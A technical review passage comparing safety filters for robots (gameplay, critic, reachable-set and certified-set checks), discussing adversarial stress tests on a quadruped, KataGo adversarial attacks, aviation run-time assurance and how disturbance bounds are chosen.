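| Fallback alone | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Task policy alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Gameplay filter | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.84–0.89 |
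| Critic filter | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

Nguyen and colleagues write that the gameplay filter is "only exploited by its associated BUST disturbance", the attacker trained against it. They add that the filter's robustness forced this attacker to learn strong attacks, which also worked on the other controllers. They conclude that random disturbances are a much easier test than trained attackers, and the table supports this. A developer who tested only with random disturbances would have reported a safe rate above 80 per cent for a filter that a trained attacker defeats in 97 per cent of games.

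The gameplay filter performed worse than its description suggests. It failed in more than half of its games against each trained attacker, including those trained against other controllers. Against the attacker trained to defeat it, the filter survived 30 of 1,000 games. That attacker used only permitted disturbances, and the worst-case argument for simulating a single match implies that the filter should be safe against all of them.

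The gameplay filter also compares unfavourably with the bare fallback. If the simulated adversary were perfect, a filter would be as safe as its fallback, because it would hand over control before the situation became hopeless. Against the strongest attacker, however, the fallback alone survived 170 games and the gameplay filter only 30. Both started from the same states, so the fallback survived and the filtered robot fell from at least 140 of them. In those games, the filter probably let the task policy act for too long. Part of the loss may also come from the switch to the crouched stance inside the target set, which only the filter makes.

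These results don't show that the critic filter is safer than the gameplay filter. The critic filter's lowest score was 0.10, but a better attacker might have reduced it to below 0.03.

### How many starting states were recoverable?

A safe rate of 0.03 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 1,000 starting states were in the maximal safe set, since even a perfect filter can fail from states outside it. If 5 per cent of the starting states were in the set, the gameplay filter failed from at least 40 per cent of those. That figure rises to at least 85 per cent if 20 per cent were in the set, and to at least 96 per cent if 80 per cent were.

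Nguyen and colleagues don't report this share or explain how they drew the starting states. The share can't be calculated from the table either, because a robot that survives one attacker might fall against another, and a better controller might have prevented a fall.

Many of the simulated games may have started with the robot already off balance. Under the task policy alone, the simulated robot fell in 97 per cent of games with random pushes of at most 50 N, but the physical robot withstood steady pulls of 59 to 97 N. Long games or a less stable simulated robot could also explain the falls.

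The operational design domain suggests a harsher interpretation, because Nguyen and colleagues permit the robot to start only in the target set of crouched stances. If the 1,000 states came from that set, all of them should have been recoverable, and a safe rate of 0.03 would mean that the filter almost always failed within its design domain.

The race-car test avoided this problem by starting only from states where the fallback survives the exact disturbance. Researchers could partially do the same for the quadruped by keeping only starting states from which at least one controller survives every known attacker, and reporting the safe rate on these. Some of these states might still be impossible to survive under the worst-case disturbance, but the starting state would not explain the filter's falls against known attackers, because another controller had stayed up against the same attacks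 from there.

### Specially trained attackers also miss

In the stress test, the gameplay filter's attacker was more harmful to both the fallback and the critic filter than their own attackers were, even though an attacker trained against one frozen controller should be the most harmful to that controller. The fallback survived 37 per cent of games against its own attacker and 17 per cent against the gameplay filter's. For the critic filter, the figures were 44 and 10 per cent, and its own attacker was the least effective of the four against it. With 1,000 games per pair, gaps of 20 and 34 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance.

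This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can miss the worst disturbance by a wide margin. The attackers had an easier task than the adversary in joint training because their target did not change while they learned. If Nguyen and colleagues had tested each controller only against its own attacker, the critic filter would have appeared safe in 44 per cent of games.

Oh and colleagues warn that an adversary trained against the fallback is not necessarily the worst for other actions, and in *Winning a Won Game* they apply this warning to the filtered robot as a whole. In the stress test, the gameplay filter stayed safe in 42 per cent of games against the attacker trained against the fallback, and in 3 per cent against the attacker trained against the filter itself. A filter that simulates only the first kind of attack will miss many of the failures the second kind can cause.

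The pendulum game of Wang and colleagues provides similar evidence from a much smaller problem, in which the adversary chooses a single number, the torque. For both advantage actor-critic (A2C) and soft actor-critic (SAC), they matched every controller against every adversary from three training methods: MAGICS, the ablation, and a baseline that also gives all the networks the same learning rate.

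| Controller | Wins against its own adversary | Wins against the most harmful of the three |
|---|---|---|
| MAGICS, A2C | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| Ablation, A2C | 40.6% | 36.4% |
| Baseline, A2C | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| MAGICS, SAC | 66.5% | 63.3% |
| Ablation, SAC | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Baseline, SAC | 80.3% | 60.3% |

In five of the six cases, an adversary from another training run did more harm than the one the controller had trained with. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but the baseline's 20-point gap with soft actor-critic is too large for that. It shows that testing a controller only against its own training partner can understate the harm other adversaries can do. The adversaries from other runs had all trained against other controllers, so an adversary trained specifically against each controller might have done even more harm.

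A gameplay filter could use these differences by simulating several matches, each against a different adversary. A simulated fall is proof whichever adversary caused it, so adding matches could only increase the number of fatal actions caught. ISAACS already stores past adversaries on its leaderboard, so the main requirement would be more computing time.

Handwritten attacks are a useful addition because they do not share the filter's errors, whereas an attacker built from the same kind of network may share some of them. Givens and colleagues tested their filters for two aircraft against two pursuers. One turned towards its target as fast as it could, and the other followed the worst disturbance according to a trained DeepReach network. The runs started from states that the exact solution confirms as safe. In the six-variable game, the learned pursuer was clearly more dangerous to an aircraft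 with a DeepReach filter, causing collisions in 9.8 per cent of runs, compared with 3.4 per cent for the simple rule. In the three-variable game, the learned pursuer caused collisions in 4.0 per cent of runs and the simple rule in 4.6 per cent. The results varied too much between training runs to show that the rule was better, but it was at least competitive.

### Evidence from the game of Go

Go programs that learn by playing against themselves have a similar weakness. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and these opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against it. They were poor Go players by ordinary standards, but they won by leading KataGo into positions that it misjudged. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against such attackers.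 Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

Like the gameplay filter, KataGo simulates the future before it acts. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will play roughly as KataGo would, and KataGo still lost to an opponent that played differently. Similarly, simulating three seconds of robot motion accurately doesn't help if the filter simulates the wrong pushes.

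In other respects the comparison is weaker. A Go opponent can spend a hundred moves building an unusual position, while a push of at most 50 N has to topple a robot through ordinary mechanics, so there may be fewer strange attacks to find. KataGo also learned from opponents that were trying to win at Go, whereas the filter's adversary trains only to cause failure. The Go results show that a strong record in self-play is poor evidence of worst-case safety, but they don't measure how often a robot's filter will fail. The quadruped stress test gives more direct evidence of that failure rate.

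### Exact answers for larger systems

For the race car, researchers could compute the true worst-case record of the match filter with existing methods. In its simplest form, this filter chooses an action π(x) that depends only on the current state. Someone could run the filter once in each of the 91 million cells, store its actions, and solve

V_π(x) = min{ g(x), min over d of V_π(f(x, π(x), d)) }.

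This is the Isaacs equation with the controller fixed, so only the disturbance is left to optimise. The states with V_π below zero are those from which some permitted disturbance defeats the filter. With a horizon of 50 steps, storing the actions would take fewer than five billion simulated steps, which a modern graphics processor could handle. The grid would have to be fine enough near the states where the filter switches controllers. Oh and colleagues did this kind of calculation for their pendulum.

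Beyond six variables, exact solutions are available only for systems with a special structure. The aircraft game of Givens and colleagues has six state variables when it describes each aircraft separately, but only the relative position and heading matter for a collision. They therefore took the exact solution from a three-variable grid with 81 points per variable and used it to check 395,678 random states of the six-variable game. They had no exact solution for their systems with 9 and 13 variables.

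Researchers could also build larger test problems from small ones. Eighteen copies of the cart, each with its own wall, brakes and disturbance, form a system with 36 state variables. The system's safety value is the lowest of the eighteen individual values, each of which can be calculated exactly with the single-cart formula. An adversary would have to find the cart in the most danger and push it. If it often failed, there would be little reason to trust it on a quadruped, but success would be weaker evidence that it works there, because the carts have no foot contacts and the worst push on each one is simple.

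### A bound on the adversary's shortfall

A match would become a proof if someone could limit how far its adversary falls short of the worst case. Let J(x, d) be the lowest safety margin that the tested plan reaches from state x under the disturbance sequence d. The shortfall is

s(x) = J(x, d_learned) − min over d of J(x, d).

If s(x) never exceeds some number s̄, a plan that finishes its match with a margin of at least s̄ is safe against every permitted disturbance, up to the match's horizon. For example, when the adversary pushes at half strength, a cart that starts 2.8 m from the wall at 3 m/s stops 0.23 m short of it in the match, but its worst-case safety value is −0.2 m. The shortfall is 0.43 m, so a filter that required this much margin would correctly reject the plan. At 5 m/s the shortfall is 1.19 m, so a single limit for all speeds would have to be at least that large, which is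 far more margin than the filter needs at low speed.

s(x) is difficult to compute because it contains the true worst case, which the adversary was meant to find. Reachable sets can bound the worst case from the other side, since they cover every disturbance. The sets would have to describe the same plan as the match, in which the neural fallback reacts to each push, but the sets in *ISAACS* describe a linear tracker. For a walking robot, foot contacts would again make such sets hard to compute.

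Givens and colleagues train without a learned adversary because they can compute the worst disturbance directly from their equations of motion and the slope of the value function. The network still satisfies the Isaacs equation only approximately, so they measured its error at 200,000 random combinations of state and remaining time. For the six-variable aircraft game they found, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the error stays below 0.033 on 99 per cent of such combinations. If that held everywhere, the learned safety value would be too high by at most 0.033 over the one-second horizon, which is small compared with the collision radius of 0.25. But the remaining 1 per cent of combinations may contain the states that an attacker would seek out. The method also needs equations of motion, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide.

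### Repeated attacks by independent teams

For legged robots, repeated attacks are the most practical source of evidence. A successful attack proves that the filter fails in the simulator. If many serious attacks failed, we would have more reason to trust the filter than if only one attacker had tried, although one failed attack proves nothing by itself.

The stress test shows how to make such attempts more informative. Researchers should test every controller against every attacker and report each controller's lowest score, because its own attacker may be one of the weakest. They should also train several attackers against each controller, using different random seeds. This would also test whether the strongest attacker in the stress test resulted from the gameplay filter's robustness or from a lucky training run.

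Outside teams should test a filter because its developers tend to attack it with the same algorithms and network designs they used to build it. An outside team could combine handwritten attacks with direct search over sequences of pushes, and concentrate on the moments when the filter hands over control. Nguyen and colleagues have released their software, so another laboratory could start with the existing gameplay filter.

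## What does a stronger guarantee cost?

A filter that checks every permitted disturbance doesn't depend on the learned adversary, but it rejects some plans that would have been safe. Some of this caution comes from the guarantee itself. At 3 m/s, the permitted disturbance adds 75 cm to the cart's stopping distance, so even the exact filter makes it brake that much earlier. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this extra caution is the designers' choice. Designers can remove pushes they don't care about from the operational design domain, and a robot that guards against the pushes they do care about isn't too cautious. They point out that nobody certifies a lift for only 95 per cent of the loads up to its stated limit.

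The check causes the rest of the performance loss. This is the loss beyond what the exact filter would incur for the same disturbance bound, and it differs between the four views.

### Four measures of cost

A filter is conservative to the extent that it forbids safe actions, so measuring conservativeness requires the exact safe set. Measuring the intervention rate requires only a log of the filter's decisions. Lost task performance means slower journeys, lower scores or unfinished jobs. Computing time limits how often the filter can decide and affects what hardware the robot has to carry.

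These measures can give different results. If the cart has stopped at the wall and its task policy keeps commanding it forward, the filter overrides every later command without reducing task performance. Intervening early can also disrupt the task less than intervening late. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares two filters on a Franka robot arm moving past a fixed obstacle, one using a reachability value and the other only the distance to the obstacle. On three tasks, the reachability filter began correcting between 0.9 and 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, and the distance filter about 0.1 seconds before. The arm did not collide under either filter. With the reachability filter, it travelled a shorter distance along the obstacle's surface and moved more smoothly.

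A filter's drawbacks also have to be weighed against those of a sturdier task policy. When Nguyen and colleagues pulled on a Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter kept it upright in 8 of 10 runs. Without a filter, their own walking gait failed in all 10, while the manufacturer's built-in walking controller kept the robot upright in 7 of 10. Both the filter and the built-in controller kept it upright in all five of their runs in which the force stayed within 50 N. Ten hand-pulled runs are too few to tell whether the filter does better than the built-in controller, but they suggest that much of the filter's benefit depends on how fragile the task policy is.

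### The rival filters on one car

Only the race-car experiment by Hsu and colleagues tests reachable sets, simulated matches and the critic on the same system. The safety rates below are for the exact worst disturbance. The paper shows intervention rates only in a plot, so the last column follows its description of them.

| Filter | Safe runs | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets, 50 steps ahead | 100% | More than the exact filter |
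| One simulated match | 99% | Close to the exact filter |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | 100% | Similar to reachable sets |
| Critic, sign of the value only | 94% | Not described |

In *ISAACS*, Hsu and colleagues call the added conservativeness of the reachable sets "moderate". In a later paper that all three also co-wrote, Nguyen and colleagues report five times as many overrides as with the exact filter and call the added conservativeness "significant". They propose an alternative to reachable sets, so they have a reason to stress this drawback, but both descriptions can be fair. If overrides rose from 2 to 10 per cent of time steps, for example, that would be a five-fold increase, but the task policy would still be in control most of the time.

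On this car, the tuned critic and the reachable sets both prevented every crash, and the critic intervened about as often as the reachable sets, so the proof alone does not explain the extra interventions. Only the reachable sets came with a theorem, which holds if the bound on the linearisation error is valid. The simulated match avoided most of the extra interventions but crashed in 1 per cent of runs.

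One car and one task policy are a narrow basis for a general rule. The task policy was a trajectory optimiser with a penalty for approaching obstacles, and a more reckless one would have triggered every filter more often. A critic threshold between 0 and 0.05 might have prevented every crash with fewer interventions. Testing against the exact disturbance showed that 0.05 was enough on the car, but engineers have no such test for a quadruped. Hsu and colleagues say the tuning is difficult before deployment.

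They report no computing times. A rough count suggests that computing the sets takes little computation for a machine this small. Over 50 steps, the filter multiplies up to 250 generators at a time by a 5 × 5 matrix, which takes about 160,000 multiplications. That is fewer than in three passes through a network with 69,634 parameters, and the filter needs 50 passes through the controller network to produce the reference. The derivatives, the tracking controller and the collision tests require further computation.

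### Where the extra interventions come from

The match filter and the set filter use the same fallback network, yet the match filter intervened almost as rarely as the exact filter. A weak fallback therefore explains few of the set filter's extra interventions. The remaining explanation is how the set filter turns the fallback into a tube.

Linearisation probably contributed little in this experiment, because the 5 per cent allowance makes each set only 5 per cent wider if the tracking controller stays the same. A proven error bound can widen the sets much more. In the scalar example with the curvature term 0.1δ², the proven tube widens to span −1 to 1. The true deviations span only −0.41 to 1, because the curvature always pushes in the positive direction. A symmetric tube must allow for the same error on both sides, so an obstacle at −0.6 would make the filter reject a safe plan.

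The shapes used to enclose the reachable states add further conservatism. The simulated car is 20 cm wide and half a metre long, and the road is 1.2 m wide. A 20 cm wide obstacle in the middle leaves a 50 cm gap on either side, so a car centred in one of the gaps has 15 cm of clearance on each side. Suppose the rear of the car may be 10 cm off its path and its heading 0.1 radians off. The heading error moves the front by another 5 cm, so the two errors together use up the clearance if they point the same way. Under feedback they seldom do, because a car that has drifted left is usually already steering right. A zonotope can represent this link between position and heading, but a box around the same states also includes states where both errors point the same way.

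Following a fixed plan with limited brakes increases the distance the cart needs to stop. The undisturbed reference brakes fully from 3 m/s and stops after 1.5 seconds, having travelled 2.25 m. Under the worst disturbance, the real cart is 56 cm further on at that point and still moving at 0.75 m/s. The neural fallback would respond to the cart's actual motion, keep braking fully and stop within 3 m. The stored plan contains no more braking, so the linear tracker has to stop the cart. Its correction is proportional to the deviation and must stay within the brakes' limit at the largest deviation, so it brakes too gently at all smaller ones. With a critically damped tracker (one that returns to the reference as fast as it can without oscillating), the cart stops after about 3.09 m. A filter that uses this plan rejects every state with between 3 and 3.09 m left to stop, although the fallback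 could handle them.

Nine centimetres is a small loss, but a fixed plan loses more when the fallback could go in more than one direction. Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. The neural fallback passes on whichever side a gust pushes the car towards. The stored plan fixes one side in advance, so if the gust pushes the car the other way, the car has to steer back against it. The tube then includes states on the wrong side of the obstacle, and the check fails. This would help explain why the tree of sets in *TreeReach* leads to far fewer interventions than a single tube.

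No published experiment measures how much of the excess comes from each source. A simple one would run the match filter with the stored plan and linear tracker in place of the neural fallback. If the filter's intervention rate rose close to the rate with reachable sets, the fixed plan would be the main cause, and better set shapes would not help much.

### When filtering costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that a safety filter need not make a task policy worse, as many researchers assume any filter must, provided the policy trains with the filter in place. During training, the policy proposes an action a in state x, the filter φ turns it into φ(x, a), and the policy receives the reward for the action the machine carries out.

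The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which has two properties in every state of the maximal safe set:

- φ(x, a) is a safe action, whatever a is.
- If a is already safe, φ(x, a) = a.

The proof compares two problems. In one, the policy may propose anything and the filter corrects it. In the other, the policy may choose only safe actions. Let W be the best total reward obtainable from a state, with later rewards discounted by γ. In the filtered problem it satisfies

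W(x) = max over all a of { r(x, φ(x, a)) + γ E[W(x')] },

where r is the reward, E is the average over random outcomes, and x' is the state that follows φ(x, a). As a runs through all actions, φ(x, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. It never leaves them, by the first property, and it reaches all of them, by the second. The maximum is therefore the same as

max over safe a of { r(x, a) + γ E[W(x')] },

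which is the equation for the problem with only safe actions. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best policy behind the filter earns exactly as much as the best safe policy. Training is also safe from the start, and any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind converges on the filtered one too.

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, which may collect less reward than an unsafe one. It requires training to start inside the maximal safe set, rewards to be bounded, and the filter's output to depend only on the current state and proposed action. The set-based filter violates the last condition because its output also depends on its stored plan. A match filter that decides for several steps at a time violates it too. Treating the stored plan as part of the state can repair the argument, but the task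 policy would then need to observe the plan as well.

If the filter is too cautious, φ(x, a) no longer reaches all the safe actions. Training is still safe and still converges, but only to the best policy that the filter permits. Suppose the cart has to travel 10 m from rest and stop at the wall, can accelerate at 2 m/s², and meets no disturbance. With the exact filter, which requires a distance of at least v²/3 from the wall, the fastest trip takes 4.83 seconds. With a filter built on the weak fallback, which requires v²/2, it takes 5.48 seconds, 13 per cent longer, and further training cannot shorten it. A filter that always kept the cart 20 cm from the wall would prevent it from completing the task.

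The paper's abstract gives the result for a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the proof covers only a perfect one. The result also holds for a less permissive filter, provided it always returns a safe action and passes every action that some best safe policy would take. That policy is then still available, and no safe policy can beat it. Blocking safe actions that the policy never takes therefore doesn't reduce the best achievable performance. The effect of a filter's caution depends on the task, so a filter that does no harm when carrying parcels may greatly reduce performance in a race.

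The paper's experiments fit this reading. A simulated car either drove to a goal among four pillars or circled as fast as it could inside a square wall. One filter simulated the fallback until the car stopped, and another used the learned value. Neither filter was perfect, so the theorem did not predict their results. Over five training runs per task, the simulation filter allowed no violations, and the value filter allowed fewer than either unfiltered method. The filtered policies ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. The simulation filter also made training faster on the circling task, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall. But the tests included no adversarial disturbance, and the fallback was easy because the car could stop almost anywhere.

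### Training inside the filter, or adding it afterwards

Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to two competing robots. They prove that if both robots train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, neither could do better by switching to another safe policy. The argument is the same as for one robot. A perfect filter passes every safe action, so any safe improvement would also have been available during training. The result does not cover an opponent that breaks the safety rules.

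Their touchdown game allows a direct test of when to add the filter. They trained four kinds of task policy without a filter, each with a different way of discouraging violations, then played each policy with and without one. The table gives the results for the version in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| How the task policy trained | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe without filter | Safe with filter |
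|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for each violation | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Limit enforced by an adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Inside the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training lowered the best unfiltered policy's win rate by 22 percentage points and made it no safer. The exact drop is uncertain because that policy's results varied widely between training runs, but three of the four policies won less often with the filter. The policy trained with the filter active won most often and was the safest. In the symmetric version, where both robots try to score, adding the filter after training changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, and the policy trained with it again won most often, at 76.5 per cent against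 56.0 for the next best.

According to Wu and colleagues, the losses occurred because the other policies had been trained without the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct. This weakens one of the main attractions of safety filters, which is that an engineer can add one to any task policy. To keep the policy's performance, the engineer may have to retrain it with the filter in place.

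They also measured how badly the strongest opponent in the tournament could beat each policy in the symmetric game. It led the policy trained inside the filter by 11 percentage points and the others by 54 to 75. These opponents came from the existing pool, and none was trained specifically to defeat the filtered policy. The quadruped stress test suggests that an opponent trained to do so could do considerably better.

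A less visible drawback of training a task policy with a safety filter is that the policy may come to depend on the filter. An unsafe proposal has the same consequences as the safe action that replaces it, so training does not penalize a proposal for being unsafe. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this dependence by training 880 policies with various filters and testing them with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. A robot whose policy depends on its filter lacks the second layer of protection that a policy able to avoid unsafe actions by itself would provide. This matters most when the filter relies on a learned critic or a learned adversary, because the policy can't be counted on to avoid unsafe actions that the filter misses.

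Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about claims that safety involves no trade-off. They reran earlier studies of safe learning with the original code, and almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they removed differences in starting conditions and tuning. Wu and colleagues partly address this problem by giving every method the same learning algorithm, network and training schedule, and by training each five times.

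### What aviation asks of a filter

In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with a safety filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin. The system continually predicts the path of one standard recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull-up, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

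The designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They therefore put avoiding nuisance activations, which interrupt a pilot who has the aircraft under control, ahead of preventing every possible crash. As a result, the system acts very late, when a pilot who had seen the danger would already have pulled up. Pilots can switch the system off, so one that annoyed them might protect nobody. Reachable-set methods reverse this priority and accept extra interventions so that no permitted disturbance can cause a failure, but a robot's operator can also switch off its safety filter.

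The aircraft system resembles a simulated match without an adversary, with a safety buffer in place of the worst-case disturbance. Its recovery is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. NASA later flew a version on a small drone. This version predicts three escapes (left, straight ahead and right) and intervenes only when the last available one is about to be lost. The same idea would reduce unnecessary interventions by a set-based filter without weakening the proof. A task action needs only one safe fallback plan, so the filter could check several and reject the action only if all of them failed.

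Civil aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM International's F3269, first published in 2017. It describes run-time assurance, the aviation term for safety filtering. An aircraft may use a complex function that nobody can fully verify, such as a learned controller, if a monitor watches it and a switch can hand control to a recovery function. The developer has to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a level appropriate to the hazard, while the complex function can remain less trusted.

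Most learned safety filters put neural networks on the wrong side of that division. In a critic filter, one network is the monitor and another is the recovery function. In a gameplay filter, the monitor depends on a learned adversary and the recovery function on a learned fallback. The set-based filter comes closest to the standard's design because its network only proposes a plan, which conventional code checks and a linear tracker carries out. But the original version hands control to the unverified network when the plan runs out, so it would need a verified terminal set to fit that design.

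### The four checks compared

In the last column, only the race-car entries come from tests on a common machine. The other entries give what researchers measured for each check in their own tests.

| Check | What passing it proves | Main assumptions | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-reachable sets | The plan is safe against every permitted disturbance up to the horizon, or for all time if it ends in a verified terminal set | Correct model, known state, valid bound on linearisation error | About five times the exact filter's interventions on the race car |
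| One simulated match | The plan survives one attack; it is safe against all of them only if that attack is the worst | Correct simulator, worst-case adversary, reliable target set | Interventions close to the exact filter's on the race car; 2.5 times the unfiltered travel time for a quadruped on uneven ground; about 3.5 checks per second |
| Learned safety value | Nothing for a trained network; safety for all time if the value is exact | Accurate critic and, for a simple threshold, a switch that Borquez shows must come at least one control cycle early | Interventions similar to reachable sets on the race car after tuning; 50 decisions per second on a small onboard computer |
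| Safe set certified beforehand | A limit on the share of unsafe states, or safety throughout the set if the proof is formal | For a statistical certificate, the same fallback, disturbances and distribution of states as in the test; for a formal one, a correct model | 688 simulated runs without a failure for a 1 per cent risk at 99.9 per cent confidence; 92 minutes for a formal error bound with two state variables; no extra check at runtime |

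## Do the assumed disturbances match the real world?

All four checks assume a model f and a disturbance bound D, and a small error in either can invalidate them. For example, a cart that starts braking at 3 m/s, 3 m from a wall, stops just in time under the assumed disturbance of 0.5 m/s². If the real disturbance is 0.6 m/s², the cart hits the wall at nearly 0.8 m/s. Only measurements from the real machine can reveal this mistake, because more computation would use the same wrong bound.

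### The defence of worst-case design

Nguyen and colleagues point out that "worst-case" refers to the worst condition in a stated set, not the worst anyone can imagine. They describe the operational design domain as a "social contract" between a robot's operator and the public. A bridge rated for earthquakes up to magnitude 8 must survive all of them. Likewise, a quadruped rated for 50 N pushes must withstand them even at the worst angle for its stance.

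In their view, a worst-case assessment is not inherently more cautious than a probabilistic one, since either can be strict or lax depending on the set or distribution it assumes. Designers whose robot seems too cautious should therefore narrow its design domain.

This answers the charge of excessive caution well, but it assumes that somebody knows where to set the limit. A lift has a single weight limit, and a sensor can check the load before the lift moves, but nobody can measure in advance the next gust or the error in a simulator's model of a foot on wet tiles. Earthquake engineers often use probability to set the limit. For example, they may design a building to withstand all shaking up to a level that has a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. So the two approaches can work together, with probability setting the bound and worst-case design applying inside it.

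### The case for probabilistic risk

Safety analysts usually rank risks by combining the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences, according to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019). A disturbance bound includes neither. Raising the cart's bound from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s² triples its stopping distance. Whether the higher bound is justified depends on how often the larger disturbances occur and how much harm a crash would do. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* takes the most strongly probabilistic view, arguing that because the inputs are uncertain, "we can make only statistical assertions" about safety.

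However, statistical methods can miss small dangerous regions, and so can random tests of a learned safe set. In an example from *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), a common industrial method tests 59 of 2,500 cells at random. If 25 of the cells were unsafe, the method would miss all of them more than half the time.

The choice between the two views also depends on whether disturbances persist. When gusts are random and independent, the cart almost never needs the extra 75 cm that worst-case design reserves. But a slope or worn brakes disturb the cart in the same direction at every step, so the worst-case sequence is routine. Modelling errors often persist too, because a simulator with the wrong friction is wrong at every step. A probabilistic analysis that treated these errors as independent would badly underestimate the risk.

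*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) combines the two views. Its filter simulates many random futures for each possible moment of switching to the fallback and chooses the latest moment that passes. Its probabilistic guarantee holds for every distribution in a set around the sampled one. The size of this set is a Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average amount by which the disturbances have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Making every gust 0.2 m/s² stronger gives a distance of 0.2, and so does making one gust in ten stronger by 2 m/s². The guarantee requires the true distribution to lie inside the set, so the designer still has to choose a bound on how far the true distribution can be from the sampled one.

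### Errors that no push can imitate

Let F(x, u) be the real machine's next state. The disturbance bound covers the model's error in state x only if

some d in D satisfies f(x, u, d) = F(x, u).

Allowing larger forces in D doesn't help if the real disturbance acts somewhere D doesn't include. Nguyen and colleagues' general definition of D includes uneven motors, but the adversary in their experiments could only push on the torso. A weak knee motor changes the torque at the knee, and no push on the torso has exactly the same effect, so a robot with a weak knee motor is, strictly speaking, outside the design domain.

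Nguyen and colleagues' filter on the Unitree Go2 failed only in runs where the force exceeded 100 N, twice the bound. A controller with that much margin may well tolerate a weak motor too, but the margin was measured only for pushes, and nobody has measured how much of it a given motor fault would use up. The tugging tests also used an instrument on the rope to record every force, which ordinary use lacks.

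### A limit on total effort

A bound on each step treats a brief shove as though it could last forever. In *LEAP-CBF*, So and colleagues limit the total effort instead. With ℓ(d) as the effort per second of a disturbance d, for example its absolute size, the value of a state is

J(x) = min over d of ∫ ℓ(d) dt,

where the minimum covers every disturbance that drives the robot from x into failure while a fixed fallback is in control.

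For a cart that brakes at 2 m/s², the disturbance that prevents it from stopping in time with the least added speed is a sudden shove at the start. If the cart has a distance s in which to stop and is moving at speed v, the shove has to add 2√s − v, which is 0.74 m/s at 3.5 m and 3 m/s. A gust of 5 m/s² that lasts a tenth of a second adds 0.5 m/s, so the cart still stops in time. To include this gust, a bound on the disturbance at each step would have to be 5 m/s². No state would then count as safe, because the bound would allow a disturbance stronger than the brakes at every step.

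So and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that drives at constant speed past a round obstacle while the disturbance acts on its steering. A car that has just passed the obstacle is close to it but hard to crash, because the disturbance would have to turn the car around. J ranks this state among the safest. A safety value based on distance gives much less weight to the direction of travel, and a little further from the obstacle it hardly distinguishes a car in front of the obstacle from one behind it. The comparison uses a safety value computed without disturbances, so it doesn't show that a worst-case value would rank the states as badly.

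Their simplest filter switches to the fallback when J falls to a budget B. If the robot still fails, the fallback took over at the last moment when J equalled B, and causing a failure from that state takes a total disturbance effort of at least B. A disturbance whose total effort stays below B therefore cannot cause a failure. The theorem counts effort from the start of operation, but the proof only needs the effort since J last equalled B. A weak, steady wind is therefore harmless if the fallback always restores J to B before the wind's effort over that period reaches B.

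In simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s while an adversary briefly pushed the agents towards it. Bounding the disturbance at each step gave too little protection when the bound was small and kept the robot from finishing when it was large. The effort-based filter achieved a better trade-off than every bound that So and colleagues tried. It also did best on a physical Go2 that had to avoid a small drone that randomly turned towards it. However, they tested 20 thresholds for each method in simulation, so the effort budget needed tuning too. An effort budget suits brief shocks better than a bound on each step, but designers still have to find out how large the shocks are.

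### Estimating the bound while the robot walks

A robot can also measure how wrong its model is and adjust the bound. Lin, Peng and Bansal did this with a Unitree Go1 quadruped in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024). They describe the robot with only three variables, its two position coordinates on the floor and its heading, and let the disturbance act on all three. A large enough bound can then cover any modelling error, but a larger bound also makes the robot more cautious.

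The filter uses a network trained on safety values computed on a grid for 1,000 random obstacle layouts, each with its own disturbance bound. The network predicts the safety value from the robot's state, a laser rangefinder scan and the bound. When the surroundings or the bound change, the filter only has to evaluate the network again.

The program estimates the bound as follows:

1. Predict the robot's present position and heading from its state two seconds ago and the commands since then, assuming no disturbance.
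2. Divide the prediction error by two seconds, which gives an average disturbance.
3. Collect these averages over the last two seconds and drop the most extreme fifth.
4. Set the bound to their mean plus two standard deviations.

The robot had to cross an obstacle course under five controllers, with ten runs for each. On a normal floor, it succeeded in 47 of 50 runs with the adaptive filter and 19 without. When an oil-soaked tarpaulin covered the floor before the first obstacle, it succeeded in 40 runs with the filter and 2 without. One of the controllers came with its own safety system, which did not estimate disturbances. On the oily floor, that system succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and the filter in 8. In simulations, removing the disturbance estimate raised the collision rate from 0 to 22 per cent for one controller and from 8 to 79 per cent for another.

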